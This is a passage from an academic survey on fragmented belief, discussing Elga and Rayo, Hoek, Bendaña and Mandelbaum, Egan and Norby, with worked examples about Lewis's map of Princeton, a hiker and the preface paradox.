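Bjerring and Tang extend their proof about fragments to the rows of an access table, and argue that Elga and Rayo have not escaped logical omniscience. Suppose that in a single row, a student is certain of two sentences, S₁ and S₂, and knows the general rule that joining any two true sentences with "and" makes another true sentence. The rule then holds in every world the row leaves open. So in that row she is also certain of S₃, which is "S₁ and S₂", of S₄, which is "S₂ and S₃", and so on without end.

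The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the row contains the general rule. Elga and Rayo require much less, only that "and" works normally for the salient sentences. In their coin-toss model, each step takes a further act of attention. If a student attends only to S₁ and S₂ and is certain of both, she is also certain of S₃, but her credence in S₄ is still 1/2. If she attends to S₃ as well, she becomes certain of S₄, but not of "S₃ and S₄".

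Bjerring and Tang anticipate this reply. They ask why S₄ would not already be salient, since it consists entirely of sentences the student is attending to. They may well be right about S₄, but that is only a minor problem for Elga and Rayo, because S₄ is easy to infer. To restore omniscience, salience would have to spread automatically from each sentence to the next without end. Elga and Rayo rule this out by assuming that only finitely many sentences are salient in any condition. They do not specify where the spread stops, and it presumably varies with the person and how tired they are.

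Bjerring and Tang also think it is ad hoc to deny that a row can contain a general rule, since first-year logic students learn such rules and use them. Elga and Rayo can answer with their looser test for belief. A student who can state the rule and apply it correctly to the cases in front of her acts like someone who knows it. An access table can predict all of this even if no row covers every case, just as it can represent Frege's grasp of his own system. Bjerring and Tang reply to a similar suggestion that students might *also* know the rule in their stronger sense. But if a row did contain the rule in that sense, along with the other basic rules, it would predict that in some situation the student could immediately see anything provable from her premises, and no student can do that. A drawback of the defense is that it implies a logic teacher writing the rule on the board does not, at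 that moment, have the information that "and" always works normally.

Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, raises a related objection about a woman called Ola, who knows the axioms and rules of arithmetic but not that 5,801 is prime. Soysal argues that Ola can have all the relevant beliefs in one fragment, because she is doing a single task in a single context. This is a problem for anyone who assigns one fragment to each task. But Elga and Rayo's conditions also depend on what a person is attending to, and Ola's attention shifts many times during one calculation.

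So the objection fails against their account of what a competent person must see at any one moment, but it is stronger against their account of thinking. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* restates it using three formulas. The first obviously entails the second, and the second obviously entails the third, but the person cannot see that the first entails the third. If some row contains both obvious entailments, it also contains the difficult one. Elga and Rayo can reply that someone who considers the two entailments one after the other is in two different conditions. But on their own rule, every row then conditionalizes on what was obvious in each condition, so every row ends up containing both entailments and whatever follows from them.

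This is harmless for two steps but not for two hundred. Someone who had checked every line of a long proof, in any order and over several years, would be certain of the result in every situation, even if they had never put the lines together. Similarly, if Watson had considered each part of Moriarty's sentence on a different day the previous year, he would have seen through the bet immediately.

Elga and Rayo do not defend the rule in this form. Their toy model has no forgetting, and they think a more general one would probably not update every row. Egan also asks why a new insight should have to reach all of a person's fragments, when Watson only needs it in the one he is using. But since Watson enters a new condition at each step, something has to carry his results forward, at least for a while. In a realistic model, people could carry a few results forward but not many. Schwarz also finds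 this missing from existing theories of fragmentation.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes a mechanism of roughly this kind, a machine that has a limited time to turn one formula into another. It can turn a first formula into a second, and the second into a third, but it may run out of time when turning the first into the third. One could add a similar time limit to an access table, so that Watson would have to finish his analysis before his early results faded.

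## What separates one fragment from another

Elga and Rayo's table for Jack has two rows, one for the question that gives him his neighbor's name and one for the question that gives him her apartment number. A theorist could extend it to two hundred rows by adding questions asked on a Tuesday, by a stranger or in the elevator, and it would still fit everything Jack does. But a table that long would only list his behavior, and nobody could use it to predict what he will do in a situation it doesn't already include. A table with only one row would be the unified model. Anyone who divides a mind into fragments therefore has to explain where one ends and the next begins.

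Some philosophers draw the boundaries between fragments wherever the best description of a person's behavior requires them. Others think the boundaries follow the questions people face, or that they are real divisions in memory.

### The best description of behavior

Elga and Rayo want access conditions narrow enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. Jack's two rows do well on both counts. They explain a difference in what he says. A row for Tuesdays would explain nothing if he gives the same answers then as on other days.

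Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open how his memory works. A decision theorist can assign someone a credence of one-third in rain without assuming that the person's head contains a sentence about rain with the number 1/3 attached, and Elga and Rayo treat the rows of a table in the same way. This lets them compare very different minds, such as those of the many alien species in an imagined cantina. Two customers could have the same information available under the same condition, even if their minds worked in completely different ways.

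On this view, separate storage is not enough for fragmentation. If Lewis's brain had stored his beliefs about the street and the railroad in different places, but he had always used them together, they would not have been fragmented. Schwarz sets the same standard for theories that attribute beliefs in order to make sense of behavior.

Nothing determines how much extra accuracy justifies an extra row. If Lewis had hesitated slightly longer on the station platform than on the train, one theorist might give the platform its own row and another might not. Elga and Rayo mention two attitudes to such disputes. A realist would insist that one table is objectively correct. Someone who regards the tables as models would choose whichever is more fruitful and would not ask which one Lewis "really" had.

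### Answers to questions

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects that Elga and Rayo's conditions don't have to be related to what a belief is about. Suppose Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy. If beliefs guided people only under separately specified conditions, we should expect her to eat beans only when those conditions held. Yet her belief seems to explain her habit without them. Elga and Rayo could reply that the simplest table for Mary makes this belief available in nearly every row, but that would not explain why Jack can use his information for one request and not the other. On Hoek's view, every belief is an answer to a particular question, so he would say that the two requests raise different questions.

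Hoek builds on the work of several philosophers, especially Seth Yalcin. In their models, a question is a partition of the possible worlds into groups, with every world in exactly one group. Answering the question, fully or partly, means ruling out some of the groups. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, illustrates Yalcin's view with an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. The detective has settled the question when its groups are "the butler" and "not the butler", but not when they are "the butler", "the chauffeur" and "neither".

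Questions also reduce the work of thinking, because a mind answering a question only has to compute over the few groups in the partition rather than over every possible world (Murillo Vargas 2025, in *SSPP 2025*).

The simplified Princeton example has four possible towns, which are grouped differently depending on the question. In the table below, the first letter is the direction of the street and the second is the direction of the tracks (E for east-west, N for north-south).

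| Question | Groups of towns | Lewis's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the street run? | {EE, EN} and {NE, NN} | {EE, EN} |
| Which way do the tracks run? | {EE, NE} and {EN, NN} | {EN, NN} |
| Are the street and tracks parallel? | {EE, NN} and {EN, NE} | {EE, NN} |
| What is the whole layout? | {EE}, {EN}, {NE} and {NN} | None |

Lewis's beliefs conflict because no town appears in all three of his answers. But he has no answer to the fourth question, so he has not yet had to confront the conflict.

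The partitions also explain what Lewis did. According to Hoek, a decision raises a question if every complete answer to that question would settle how each option turns out. When Lewis points north from Nassau Street, his success depends on which way the street runs, so he uses his answer to the first question. On the train, it depends on which way the tracks run, and when he walks between the street and the tracks, it depends on whether they are parallel. He doesn't need to believe that the tracks run east-west, although his street fragment implied it.

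Yalcin lets a person's answers to different questions vary independently. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024), Hoek presents his view as an alternative to fragmentation, in which the answers form a connected web instead of isolated compartments. He requires people's answers to a large question to match their answers to any smaller question it contains, so someone who thinks it is March 13 must also think it is March. If someone has one opinion about Alice's and Bob's ages and another about Bob's and Carmen's, Bob has to be the same age in both.

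Lewis's three beliefs satisfy this requirement, because the first three questions in the table have no smaller question in common. But the question about the whole layout contains all three. No town matches all of his answers, so once he asks that question he has to give up at least one of them, as he did.

The requirement is too strict for some other people with divided beliefs. Elga and Rayo's first witness picks bearded men out of lineups and describes a beardless man to the police artist. Both tasks require her to settle whether the culprit had a beard, so on Hoek's view her beliefs are not even minimally rational. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain her consistent pattern of behavior.

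Mandelkern gives an example in which a contradiction seems reasonable. Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and 550 other people have one each. If someone asks whether you think Susie will win, it is natural to say no, but if they ask who you think will win, it is natural to say Susie. Your credence that she will win is 0.45 both times. Yalcin's model allows both answers to express beliefs, but Hoek's requirement does not, because the question of who will win contains the question of whether Susie will. Hoek could reply that naming Susie is only a guess.

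Dividing beliefs by question works less well when the question stays the same but access changes. Norby notes that someone may be unable to recall the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal". One could say that the letters create a new question, but then questions could be added as easily as rows in an access table. Ron, the chess player who plays well and advises badly, is a harder case. If a classmate asks him about a position he has just played well himself, Ron recommends a different move, even though the best move is the same for both of them. Kipper and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Idle Questions* that Hoek makes the link between belief and action too rigid, and that his account has problems with logical omniscience very similar to those he wanted to avoid.

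### Structures in memory

A psychological theory of fragments has to explain what happens in memory when Ron turns from his own board to his classmate's. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that fragments are separate data structures that a person can open independently. They reject a single "web of belief", in which a change to any belief leads to adjustments everywhere else. On their account, the mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment but can leave contradictions between fragments in place. New information normally changes only one fragment at a time.

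People open new fragments mainly in response to their surroundings. When you first visit a café called Bar Bert, you open a fragment headed "Bar Bert". If you learn the word "pusillanimous" there, it goes into that fragment, and you will recall it faster if something reminds you of the café. If you later become a regular and learn there that warblers pass through New York in May, that fact goes into the same fragment. If you care about warblers, you may also copy it into a fragment headed "warbler".

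Suppose you later see some birds and wonder when warblers pass through. You first search the fragment that your present surroundings have opened, and then look for one headed "warbler". If there isn't one, you try a related heading such as "bird" or "New York", preferring fragments you have used recently, and finally the largest fragment. You stop as soon as you find an answer, so you seldom open two conflicting fragments together. If you do, they merge, and the weaker of the conflicting beliefs is lost or moves elsewhere. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call merging speculative, but cite as evidence that people who have changed their minds tend to think they always held their new opinion.

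The theory therefore predicts that people store many beliefs more than once, because they use the same information in different surroundings and copy what matters to them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum find support for this in conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the bell rings without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. On their account, the training in the second room changed only the copy the dog was using there.

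They also think that the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. If all of a person's beliefs formed a single web, the hardest to change should be those about logic and arithmetic, since giving one up would require a great many other changes. But people will accept an expert's word that 2 + 2 is not 4 in some algebras, though they will hardly accept anyone's word that they are stupid or bad. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that most or all of a person's fragments contain a copy of "I am a good person."

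### Beliefs that survive a correction

Copies could also explain why people keep using information after they learn it is false. In the main experiment that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. According to the fifth message, there were gas cylinders and cans of oil paint in the room where the fire started. For one group, the next message retracted this. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the participants answered questions about the fire.

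Ninety percent of those who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas. Asked why the fire spread so quickly, one wrote that oil fires are hard to put out. On average, 4.9 of their ten inferences fitted the retracted story. In the group that read the correction immediately, over 90 percent could recall it afterward, so the readers had not simply missed it.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that participants stored the original message in one fragment, about the causes of the fire, and the correction in another. On their account, questions about causes activated the first fragment and questions about corrections activated the second. This fits the answers, but it assumes that people believe whatever they rely on when they draw such inferences. A participant who has to explain toxic fumes might mention burning paint because no other explanation is available.

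The result also fits a division by question at least as well as a division by surroundings, since the participants gave both kinds of answer on one questionnaire. The same is true of a 1992 experiment by Anderson and Kellam, who asked people to think about how firefighting might be connected with avoiding risk, and then showed them data that contradicted the connection they had come up with. The participants understood and accepted the data, and relied on it for abstract questions, but went back to their original idea for concrete cases.

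Later work has extended these findings but has not settled how people store conflicting information. In 2015 Fazio and colleagues found that reading a false claim, that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made people more likely to believe it, even if they could name the kilt when asked. In Ecker and colleagues' 2011 model of corrected misinformation, people store several copies of a claim, keep contradictory information, and sample from what they have stored. Bendaña and Mandelbaum count this as a version of their view, but sampling from one large store could produce the same mixture of answers.

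A 2008 experiment by Hupbach and colleagues provides better evidence that surroundings matter. Participants memorized twenty everyday objects from a distinctive container, such as a blue basket, and later memorized a second set laid out on a table. One group recalled what they could of the first session and then learned the second set in the original room. The other group learned it in a different room with a different experimenter.

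When the reminded group later tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The other group mixed up fewer objects, and about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the first fragment, so some of the new objects went into it, whereas a new room opened a new fragment. A single store would not explain why the errors ran in only one direction, unless each memory also carried a label for the occasion when it formed. The experiment does not show that people keep contradictory beliefs apart in this way, because one list of objects can't contradict another.

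Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to distinguish information in separate stores from information in a single store that people search badly. The difference hardly matters for their purposes, because they define a store partly by the access it allows. In his 2024 dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, Bendaña defines the minimal version of the view as the claim that access to information is best modeled as selective instead of global and always on. This version doesn't require separate structures, and Elga and Rayo could accept it too.

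### Files and fragments

Headings make Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments resemble mental files, a common idea in the philosophy of mind. A mental file holds what a person takes to be information about one thing. Jack might have one file for Beatrice Ogden and another for the woman he sometimes meets in the elevator, without realizing that they are the same person. He can use both files at once, as when he wonders whether the woman in the elevator knows Beatrice Ogden. A fragment, by contrast, can cover any number of things, and its contents belong together because the person uses them in the same circumstances. Lewis never mistook Nassau Street for two streets, so each of his fragments would contain a file on that same street, but the files would list different directions for it.

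Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that fragments and files play different roles and that a model of belief needs both. He also thinks both notions risk being either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". If a fragment is just whatever information someone uses together, calling it a fragment adds little to the observation that they use it together. If it is a definite structure in memory, psychologists may find that memory has no such structure.

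Norby gives a reason to expect a refutation. Psychologists widely accept that people remember animals with one memory system and tools with another. But a picture of an octopus can remind someone of what they know about octopuses and not of what they know about spiders, though both memories belong to the animal system. Suppose this person believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. The picture could lead them to use the first two beliefs and not the third, just as Lewis used only some of his. The boundary between their fragments would then fall within a single memory system. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can answer that their fragments are smaller than memory systems and have their own headings, but they would then have to show that the headings are better than a list of cues at predicting what people recall.

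### What would tell the three accounts apart

One test is what Lewis would have said about the railroad while he was on Nassau Street. The question-based account implies that he would have said "north-south", as he would have on the train, because the question is the same in both places. Moving to another room or waiting a week should not change his answer unless it changes what his decision depends on. If he also formed a view of the whole layout, his answers to all the smaller questions should agree with it.

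Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account predicts that a person's answer to the same question can depend on where they are. Lewis would first search the fragment that Nassau Street had opened, and he might answer "east-west" if he found anything there about the railroad. A correction should also have local effects. If a friend on Nassau Street persuaded him that the street ran northeast-southwest, he could return to his old belief when he was somewhere else, just as the dog's response came back. A reminder that opened both fragments at once should remove the conflict and make his earlier opinion hard for him to remember.

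Elga and Rayo's tables can represent either result, so their account does not predict which answer Lewis would give. It does predict that a few broad conditions will cover most of his actions, including those in situations the theorist did not use to draw up the table. If the shortest accurate table were as long as a full list of his actions, dividing him into fragments would explain nothing. Their account also differs from Bendaña and Mandelbaum's on what a discovery about the brain could show. If neuroscientists found that Lewis kept everything he knew about Princeton in a single store, Elga and Rayo would have no reason to change his table.

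## Egan: when a divided mind does better than a united one

In a 2008 paper, *Seeing and Believing*, Egan argued that some people would do better with divided beliefs however much they could remember, because some of the ways they form beliefs are unreliable. He was disputing the idea that someone with unlimited memory and time ought to have a single system of beliefs. Lewis's example suggests that idea. His divided beliefs seem like a fault, because he had a better picture of Princeton once he put the three of them together, and the obvious excuse for not doing so earlier is that people can only keep so much in mind at once.

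### Containing mistakes

Egan restates the argument in his 2021 chapter. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People form some beliefs through processes that are liable to go wrong, and they are stuck with those processes.
2. In a united mind, every belief is available for every inference and every action. A mistaken belief can therefore produce further mistakes and misdirect anything the person does.
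3. In a divided mind, a mistaken belief combines only with the other beliefs in its fragment, and guides only the behavior that the fragment controls.
4. So a person with an unreliable way of forming beliefs can be more rational divided than united.

Suppose the evidence strongly suggests that a restaurant is open. One man believes in every situation that it is closed. A second man's beliefs are split into two fragments. In one he believes it is open, and in the other he has no opinion. Although he is divided, he responds better to the evidence than the first man. Egan says the cases in his 2008 paper have a similar structure. If the person in them were united, they would have only the badly supported belief, whereas a divided person also has a fragment that gets it right.

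This conclusion is modest because it compares a divided person with the united person they would actually be, faults included, rather than with the best united person imaginable. Whether it applies to humans depends mainly on whether we really are stuck with beliefs of this kind.

### Believing first and checking later

Perception is the most likely source of unchecked beliefs. On the view philosophers associate with Descartes, people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. On the view they associate with Spinoza, as Steinberg explains, to understand an idea is already to accept it, and rejecting it comes later and takes more effort. An Ames room, for example, has a distorted shape that makes one of two people look like a giant. On the second view, a visitor believes at first that the person is a giant, and corrects this only after learning about the room. If perception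 generally works this way, people constantly have beliefs they have not yet checked, and it would be prudent not to let these guide everything at once.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, presented people with true and false statements and sometimes interrupted them as they took the statements in. The interruptions mainly led people to mistake false statements for true ones. If accepting and rejecting were equally hard, interruptions should have caused the opposite mistake about as often. In a 1993 experiment described in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, participants did a second task while reading a fictional police report in which some details were labeled as false. They recommended longer prison sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when those details favored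 the accused.

Mandelbaum's *Thinking is Believing* draws the most extreme conclusion, that nobody can consider a proposition without believing it. Later work makes this hard to accept. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated one of Gilbert's experiments but varied how plausible the statements were. With plausible statements, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert had found. With implausible statements, they more often mistook true ones for false. If acceptance always came first, plausibility should not reverse the effect. A simpler explanation is that people who forget whether a statement was true judge it by how likely it seems. This was a conference poster, not a full study, but the same explanation could cover the prison sentences, since a juror who has forgotten that a detail was labelled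 "false" will use it.

These experiments also concern sentences, while Egan's argument needs a similar result for what people see. Davies and Egan (2013), in *Delusion*, look for one in patients with strange beliefs after brain damage. A man with Capgras delusion thinks that an impostor has replaced his wife. He still recognizes her face, but he has lost the bodily response that normally comes with seeing a loved one. On their account, this experience is enough to make him believe in the impostor, and a second fault explains why he doesn't later reject the belief. One possible second fault they discuss is a failure of compartmentalization. That would fit the 2008 argument, because a man who has let the new belief change all his others has nothing independent to check it against.

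Davies and Egan acknowledge the difficulty that some patients with frontal brain damage lack the same bodily response but have no delusion. If the experience alone were enough for belief, these patients should have believed in an impostor at first and then given up the belief, but there is no evidence on whether they did. Another patient, who had recovered from being unaware of a paralysis, still felt able to get up and walk. Asked whether this was a belief, the patient answered, "I do not have a belief, just the exact opposite." Perhaps most perceptual errors are also feelings or appearances that people can have without believing them. If so, a united mind could disregard them without having to quarantine any beliefs.

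### The hiker and the sticks

An example with invented numbers shows how a divided mind could do better than a united one if the Spinozan picture were right. Over one summer, a hiker sees a hundred coiled shapes on the trail. He automatically believes that each is a snake, but eighty are sticks. He loses 1 point each time he jumps back from a stick and 10 points each time he goes home because of one. He can take a second look, which loses him 1 point but always tells him whether the shape is a snake. He loses nothing by jumping back or going home when the snake is real, because those are the right things to do.

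If the hiker is united, his belief guides everything he does. He jumps and goes home every time, and loses 80 × (1 + 10) = 880 points. If he is divided, the belief makes him jump, but a fragment that has not yet accepted it plans his route, and he takes a second look before deciding to go home. He then loses 80 × 1 for the jumps and 100 × 1 for the looks, or 180 points. The result depends on how often his eyes mislead him:

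| Sticks among the hundred shapes | Points lost if united | Points lost if divided |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 880 | 180 |
| 20 | 220 | 120 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 55 | 105 |

With fewer than ten sticks the divided hiker does worse, because he keeps double-checking beliefs that are nearly always true.

But a more cautious hiker could do just as well without dividing his beliefs. Suppose he has learned that only one shape in five is a snake, so his credence that he is seeing a snake is 0.2 each time, and that he loses 50 points if he ignores a real one. He should still jump, since his expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points if he stays put and only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if he jumps. He should also look again before he goes home, because he loses 1 point by looking, while going home at once has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. He does exactly what the divided hiker does and loses the same 180 points.

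Egan had recommended much the same remedy a few years earlier. In *I can't believe I'm stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) argued that people who discover that one of their faculties is unreliable should hold the beliefs it produces less firmly, by an amount that depends on how unreliable it is and how good their other information is. The case for division therefore works only if fallible perception also produces beliefs with too much confidence, and people cannot lower that confidence before they have to act.

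### Beliefs nobody can live by

In Egan's other example, good arguments in a philosophy class convince you that nothing ever causes anything, that there is no free will, or that past experience is no guide to the future. You can't keep such a belief in mind and still function, because planning anything assumes the opposite. Egan suggests that it may be rational to keep both the philosophical belief, which guides what you say in the seminar, and your ordinary beliefs, which guide how you play billiards afterward.

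A person with a united mind can also avoid this problem, unless they are completely certain that nothing causes anything. Someone who is 90 percent sure can reason that, if they are right, how they hit the ball makes no difference. Only the 10 percent chance that they are wrong affects the choice, so they should aim as usual. This would not help someone who found the thought so distracting that they could no longer aim.

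Another difference between the examples is that the hiker keeps a poorly supported belief away from his plans, while the philosophy student keeps away a belief that may have the better arguments on its side. Carolina Flores raised this point with Egan, who had proposed that information a person has good evidence for should be available for as many purposes as possible. For the student, wider access would be a disaster in practice. One could conclude that the division is a sensible way to get through the day but still a failing in someone who wants to know the truth. Egan thinks we need to distinguish these two kinds of assessment, but that it is not obvious how.

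### Better and worse divisions

Egan's clearest example of which divisions might be reasonable compares two drivers in Baltimore. One can recall everything she knows about Baltimore and nothing she knows about New Brunswick, and she is doing well for someone with limited attention. The other can recall everything she knows about New Brunswick and nothing she knows about Baltimore. She is doing very badly, although she has the same information divided into the same two parts.

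This rules out the simplest ways of scoring people. We can't just count fragments, since both drivers have two. We also can't count how many fragments contain a given truth, because one fragment might guide most of what a person does and another almost nothing, and Egan sees no straightforward way to measure their relative size. Cherniak had argued much earlier, in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, that we can't judge whether someone acts rationally without a theory of how they manage their memory, including the trade-offs of compartmentalizing it.

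It is also unclear how much to blame a person for failing to use information they couldn't reach. Jenkin, in *Encapsulated Failures*, describes people who are well aware of their accomplishments in some settings but can't draw on that knowledge when they judge their own worth. One could call their low opinion of themselves irrational, because they have good reasons against it, or excuse it, because they can't get at those reasons. Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, proposes asking what evidence a person has available for a particular task, rather than simply what evidence they have. The low opinion might then fit the evidence available for judging their own worth and conflict with the evidence available for writing a résumé. This describes the situation well, but something still seems to have gone wrong with a person who can't reach their evidence when they need it.

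Egan next asks how divided beliefs should change. The standard rule for a united mind is to adjust every credence to each new piece of evidence. If a divided person did this in every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike. Lucille would have learned Gretl's name in every fragment when she watched the film, and it would be a mystery how anyone became divided. A realistic model must therefore specify which evidence each fragment responds to. It must also allow for incomplete retractions, as when someone gives up a belief after its source turns out to be unreliable but keeps conclusions they drew from the belief.

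None of this establishes how people *ought* to update. In his *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan suggests that a thinker might do better the more widely an update spreads, without failing outright if it doesn't reach every fragment. That sounds right for Watson's discoveries about Moriarty's sentence. It would be bad advice for the hiker, whose division is meant to keep "there's a snake" from spreading until he has looked again. Presumably a good divided thinker spreads what they have checked and holds back the rest, but this requires a way to tell the two apart.

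Finally, a person who notices a contradiction has to repair it, which Egan calls defragmentation. Inferring everything from the contradiction would be very bad. Weighing the evidence for each side and dropping the weaker belief seems pretty good, and some ways of doing this are better than others, but Egan offers no general rule. Lewis's repair shows why a rule is hard to find, since he gave up two of his three beliefs when giving up one would have restored consistency. Sometimes it may be better to leave a contradiction alone. Johnston (2022) argues in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole set to be consistent. Someone who has to restore consistency before finding out which belief is wrong may well throw out the true one.

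### The historian's preface

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, seems to show that a careful person can hold inconsistent beliefs without being at fault. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, illustrates it with a historian called Anna, who believes every claim in her book on good grounds. She also knows she is fallible, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

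Lai uses fragmentation to argue that rationality and consistency do not conflict. If Anna's beliefs do not form a single system, the demand for consistency does not apply to her, because Lai thinks it presupposes such a system. If they do, she has every claim and its justification in mind at once, so she has no good reason to write the preface. Lai gives the example of a book with only two sentences. It would be absurd for an author who vividly remembers both sentences, and the grounds for both, to add that one of them is false.

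Neither half of this argument is convincing. If a demand for consistency does not apply to Anna, she does nothing wrong by violating it, but her beliefs are still inconsistent, as Lewis's were. And even if her memory were perfect, her sources could still be wrong. Suppose her book contains 300 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so she should be about 95 percent confident that the book contains a mistake, however clearly she remembers it. With two claims the chance of a mistake is only about 2 percent, which explains why the preface would be absurd in a two-sentence book. In reply to a similar objection, Lai says that if we had to allow for every remote possibility, such as a thief emptying the room we have just left, we could hardly believe anything. But Anna is allowing for ordinary errors that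 careful historians do make.

Anna also doesn't behave like someone with divided beliefs. Lucille's answers depend on how she is asked, and Lewis's depend on where he is, but Anna stands by each claim and by her preface whenever anyone asks. Her access to her beliefs doesn't vary, so there is no variation for fragments to explain. One can also defend her without appealing to fragments. The philosopher Peter Klein argued in 1985 that believing a large inconsistent set of propositions can be rational and even praiseworthy, because it shows a readiness to reconsider.

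### A remedy for a defect

An opponent of division can accept much of what Egan says and still think a united mind is better. Division helps the hiker because he is overconfident, the philosophy student because she cannot plan with a skeptical thought in her head, and the driver in Baltimore because her attention is limited. Without these weaknesses, they would gain nothing from division. It can also do harm, since a barrier that keeps a mistake from spreading can keep a correction from reaching it. Egan's friend, for example, went upstairs to use the computer during a power outage despite knowing exactly why it wouldn't work.

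Egan could agree that an unreliable way of forming beliefs is a defect, because he claimed only that a better memory would not cure it. The remaining dispute is over what alternative to divided beliefs people with that defect have. His opponents would have to show that such people could keep their beliefs united and hold the doubtful ones less firmly, in the time they have. Egan would have to show that they can't, and also that their divisions isolate the beliefs most likely to be wrong. Lewis's division does not seem to have done this. He later judged that both of his pictures had the directions wrong, and he never suggested that one came from a less trustworthy source than the other.

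## Critics who think fragments explain too little

Fragments are worth positing only if they explain something. Norby argues that positing them only redescribes the behavior of people like Magellan, who gives directions that fit different beliefs at different times.

### Norby's dilemma

The classical view of belief includes a simple law that people act as if what they believe were true. Magellan is an exception because he regularly fails to act on things he believes. A fragmentationist can repair the law by saying that people act as if a belief were true *whenever the fragment containing that belief is active*.

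The only meaning Norby can find for "active" is that the fragment is guiding what the person does, which includes acting as if the beliefs in it were true. The law then amounts to the claim that when people act as if the beliefs in a fragment are true, they act as if each of them is true. Nothing Magellan did could conflict with this, and it doesn't help a visitor predict which directions he will give. Psychologists have a more substantial notion of activation, in which a cue makes a memory easier to use. But Norby points out that people often fail to use knowledge that is active in this sense, so the law would be false on that reading.

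A more cautious fragmentationist could say only that people act on each of their beliefs in *some* circumstances. This isn't trivial, but it is also true of many states besides belief. Norby adapts an example from Stalnaker, who distinguished believing something from merely accepting it for a purpose. Someone tells you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know that the man's tooth isn't gold, but for the next few minutes you talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. The cautious law therefore fits you as well as it fits a believer. It also fits people who are pretending, or assuming something for the sake of argument. The classical law excludes all of these cases, because a real believer acts on the belief in a wide range of circumstances.

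The remaining option is to discover when people use particular beliefs and write those conditions into the law. Norby thinks this would work, but that one could then make the predictions from the conditions alone and drop the fragments. Psychologists already know some of these conditions. People recall a memory more readily if they have used it recently or rehearsed it often, or if something around them reminds them of it.

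Norby uses these same conditions to argue that fragments match no known division of the mind. In his octopus example, a picture prompts one belief about animals but not another, although both belong to the same memory system. Networks of associated ideas look more promising, because thinking of one idea makes linked ideas easier to recall. But these links can be temporary, depend on context or run in only one direction, and a boundary around a group of beliefs can't represent a one-way link. Jack, for example, can recall his neighbor from her name but not from her apartment number.

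If Norby is right that each memory generally has its own set of cues, then a person would use almost any two beliefs in different circumstances. If that is enough to put the two in different fragments, almost every belief would have a fragment to itself, and "fragment" would be just another word for a belief.

### What the replies achieve

In a footnote, Elga and Rayo cite Norby for the worry that an access table could become "a mere laundry-list of overly specific dispositions". Their requirement that access conditions be reasonably broad answers the charge of triviality well. In Jack's case, anyone can tell before he replies whether he has heard a name or an apartment number, so his reply could prove the table wrong.

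But if a table lists real conditions, critics can object that the conditions do all the explaining. Whether they do depends on how much each row predicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone asks Lewis the same 20 questions about the layout of Princeton in each of 10 settings. A complete list of his answers has 200 entries. If he has two maps, 50 entries are enough: 20 answers for each map, and 10 entries specifying which map he uses in each setting. In an eleventh setting, his answer to one question on which the maps disagree would show which map he was using, and we could then predict his other 19 answers.

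Separate cues for each belief would support that prediction only if the beliefs shared their cues, and beliefs that reliably share their cues are all Elga and Rayo need for a row. If Lewis's answers in the eleventh setting mixed the two maps, Norby would be right about him. Evidence could therefore support or refute the claim that fragments explain nothing, and no definition of "active" can establish it in advance.

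The argument from cued memory is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's structures in memory, but not for Elga and Rayo's tables, which don't depend on any particular account of how memory works.

The gold tooth example is harder to answer. Someone who is only playing along fails Elga and Rayo's looser test for belief because they show very little of a believer's behavior. For instance, they would not tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth. But Lewis also shows only some of the behavior of someone who believes that Nassau Street runs east-west, so on this test the two cases differ only in degree.

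Schwarz's 2004 conditions for calling someone's beliefs fragmented separate the two cases better. Some of the person's actions must be best explained by their believing something, others by their not believing it, and a change of mind must not account for the difference. The conversation about the hat fails the first condition. You know the tooth isn't gold and want to hear the story, which explains everything you say. If someone interrupted to offer you a bet on the tooth, you would bet against gold. Lewis on the train would presumably have bet that the tracks ran north-south, and on Nassau Street that the street ran east-west, while remaining sure that the two were parallel. No single map, combined with a wish to win, explains both bets and that certainty.

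Egan concedes more to the critics. He says that if theorists can change the beliefs behind each action as often as they like, they can "explain" any behavior. Some possible behavior should make it wrong to explain a person's actions by their beliefs at all. An example might be a man who pointed in a new direction at every street corner. We could suppose he had a separate mental map for each corner, but it would be more sensible to conclude that he was guessing.

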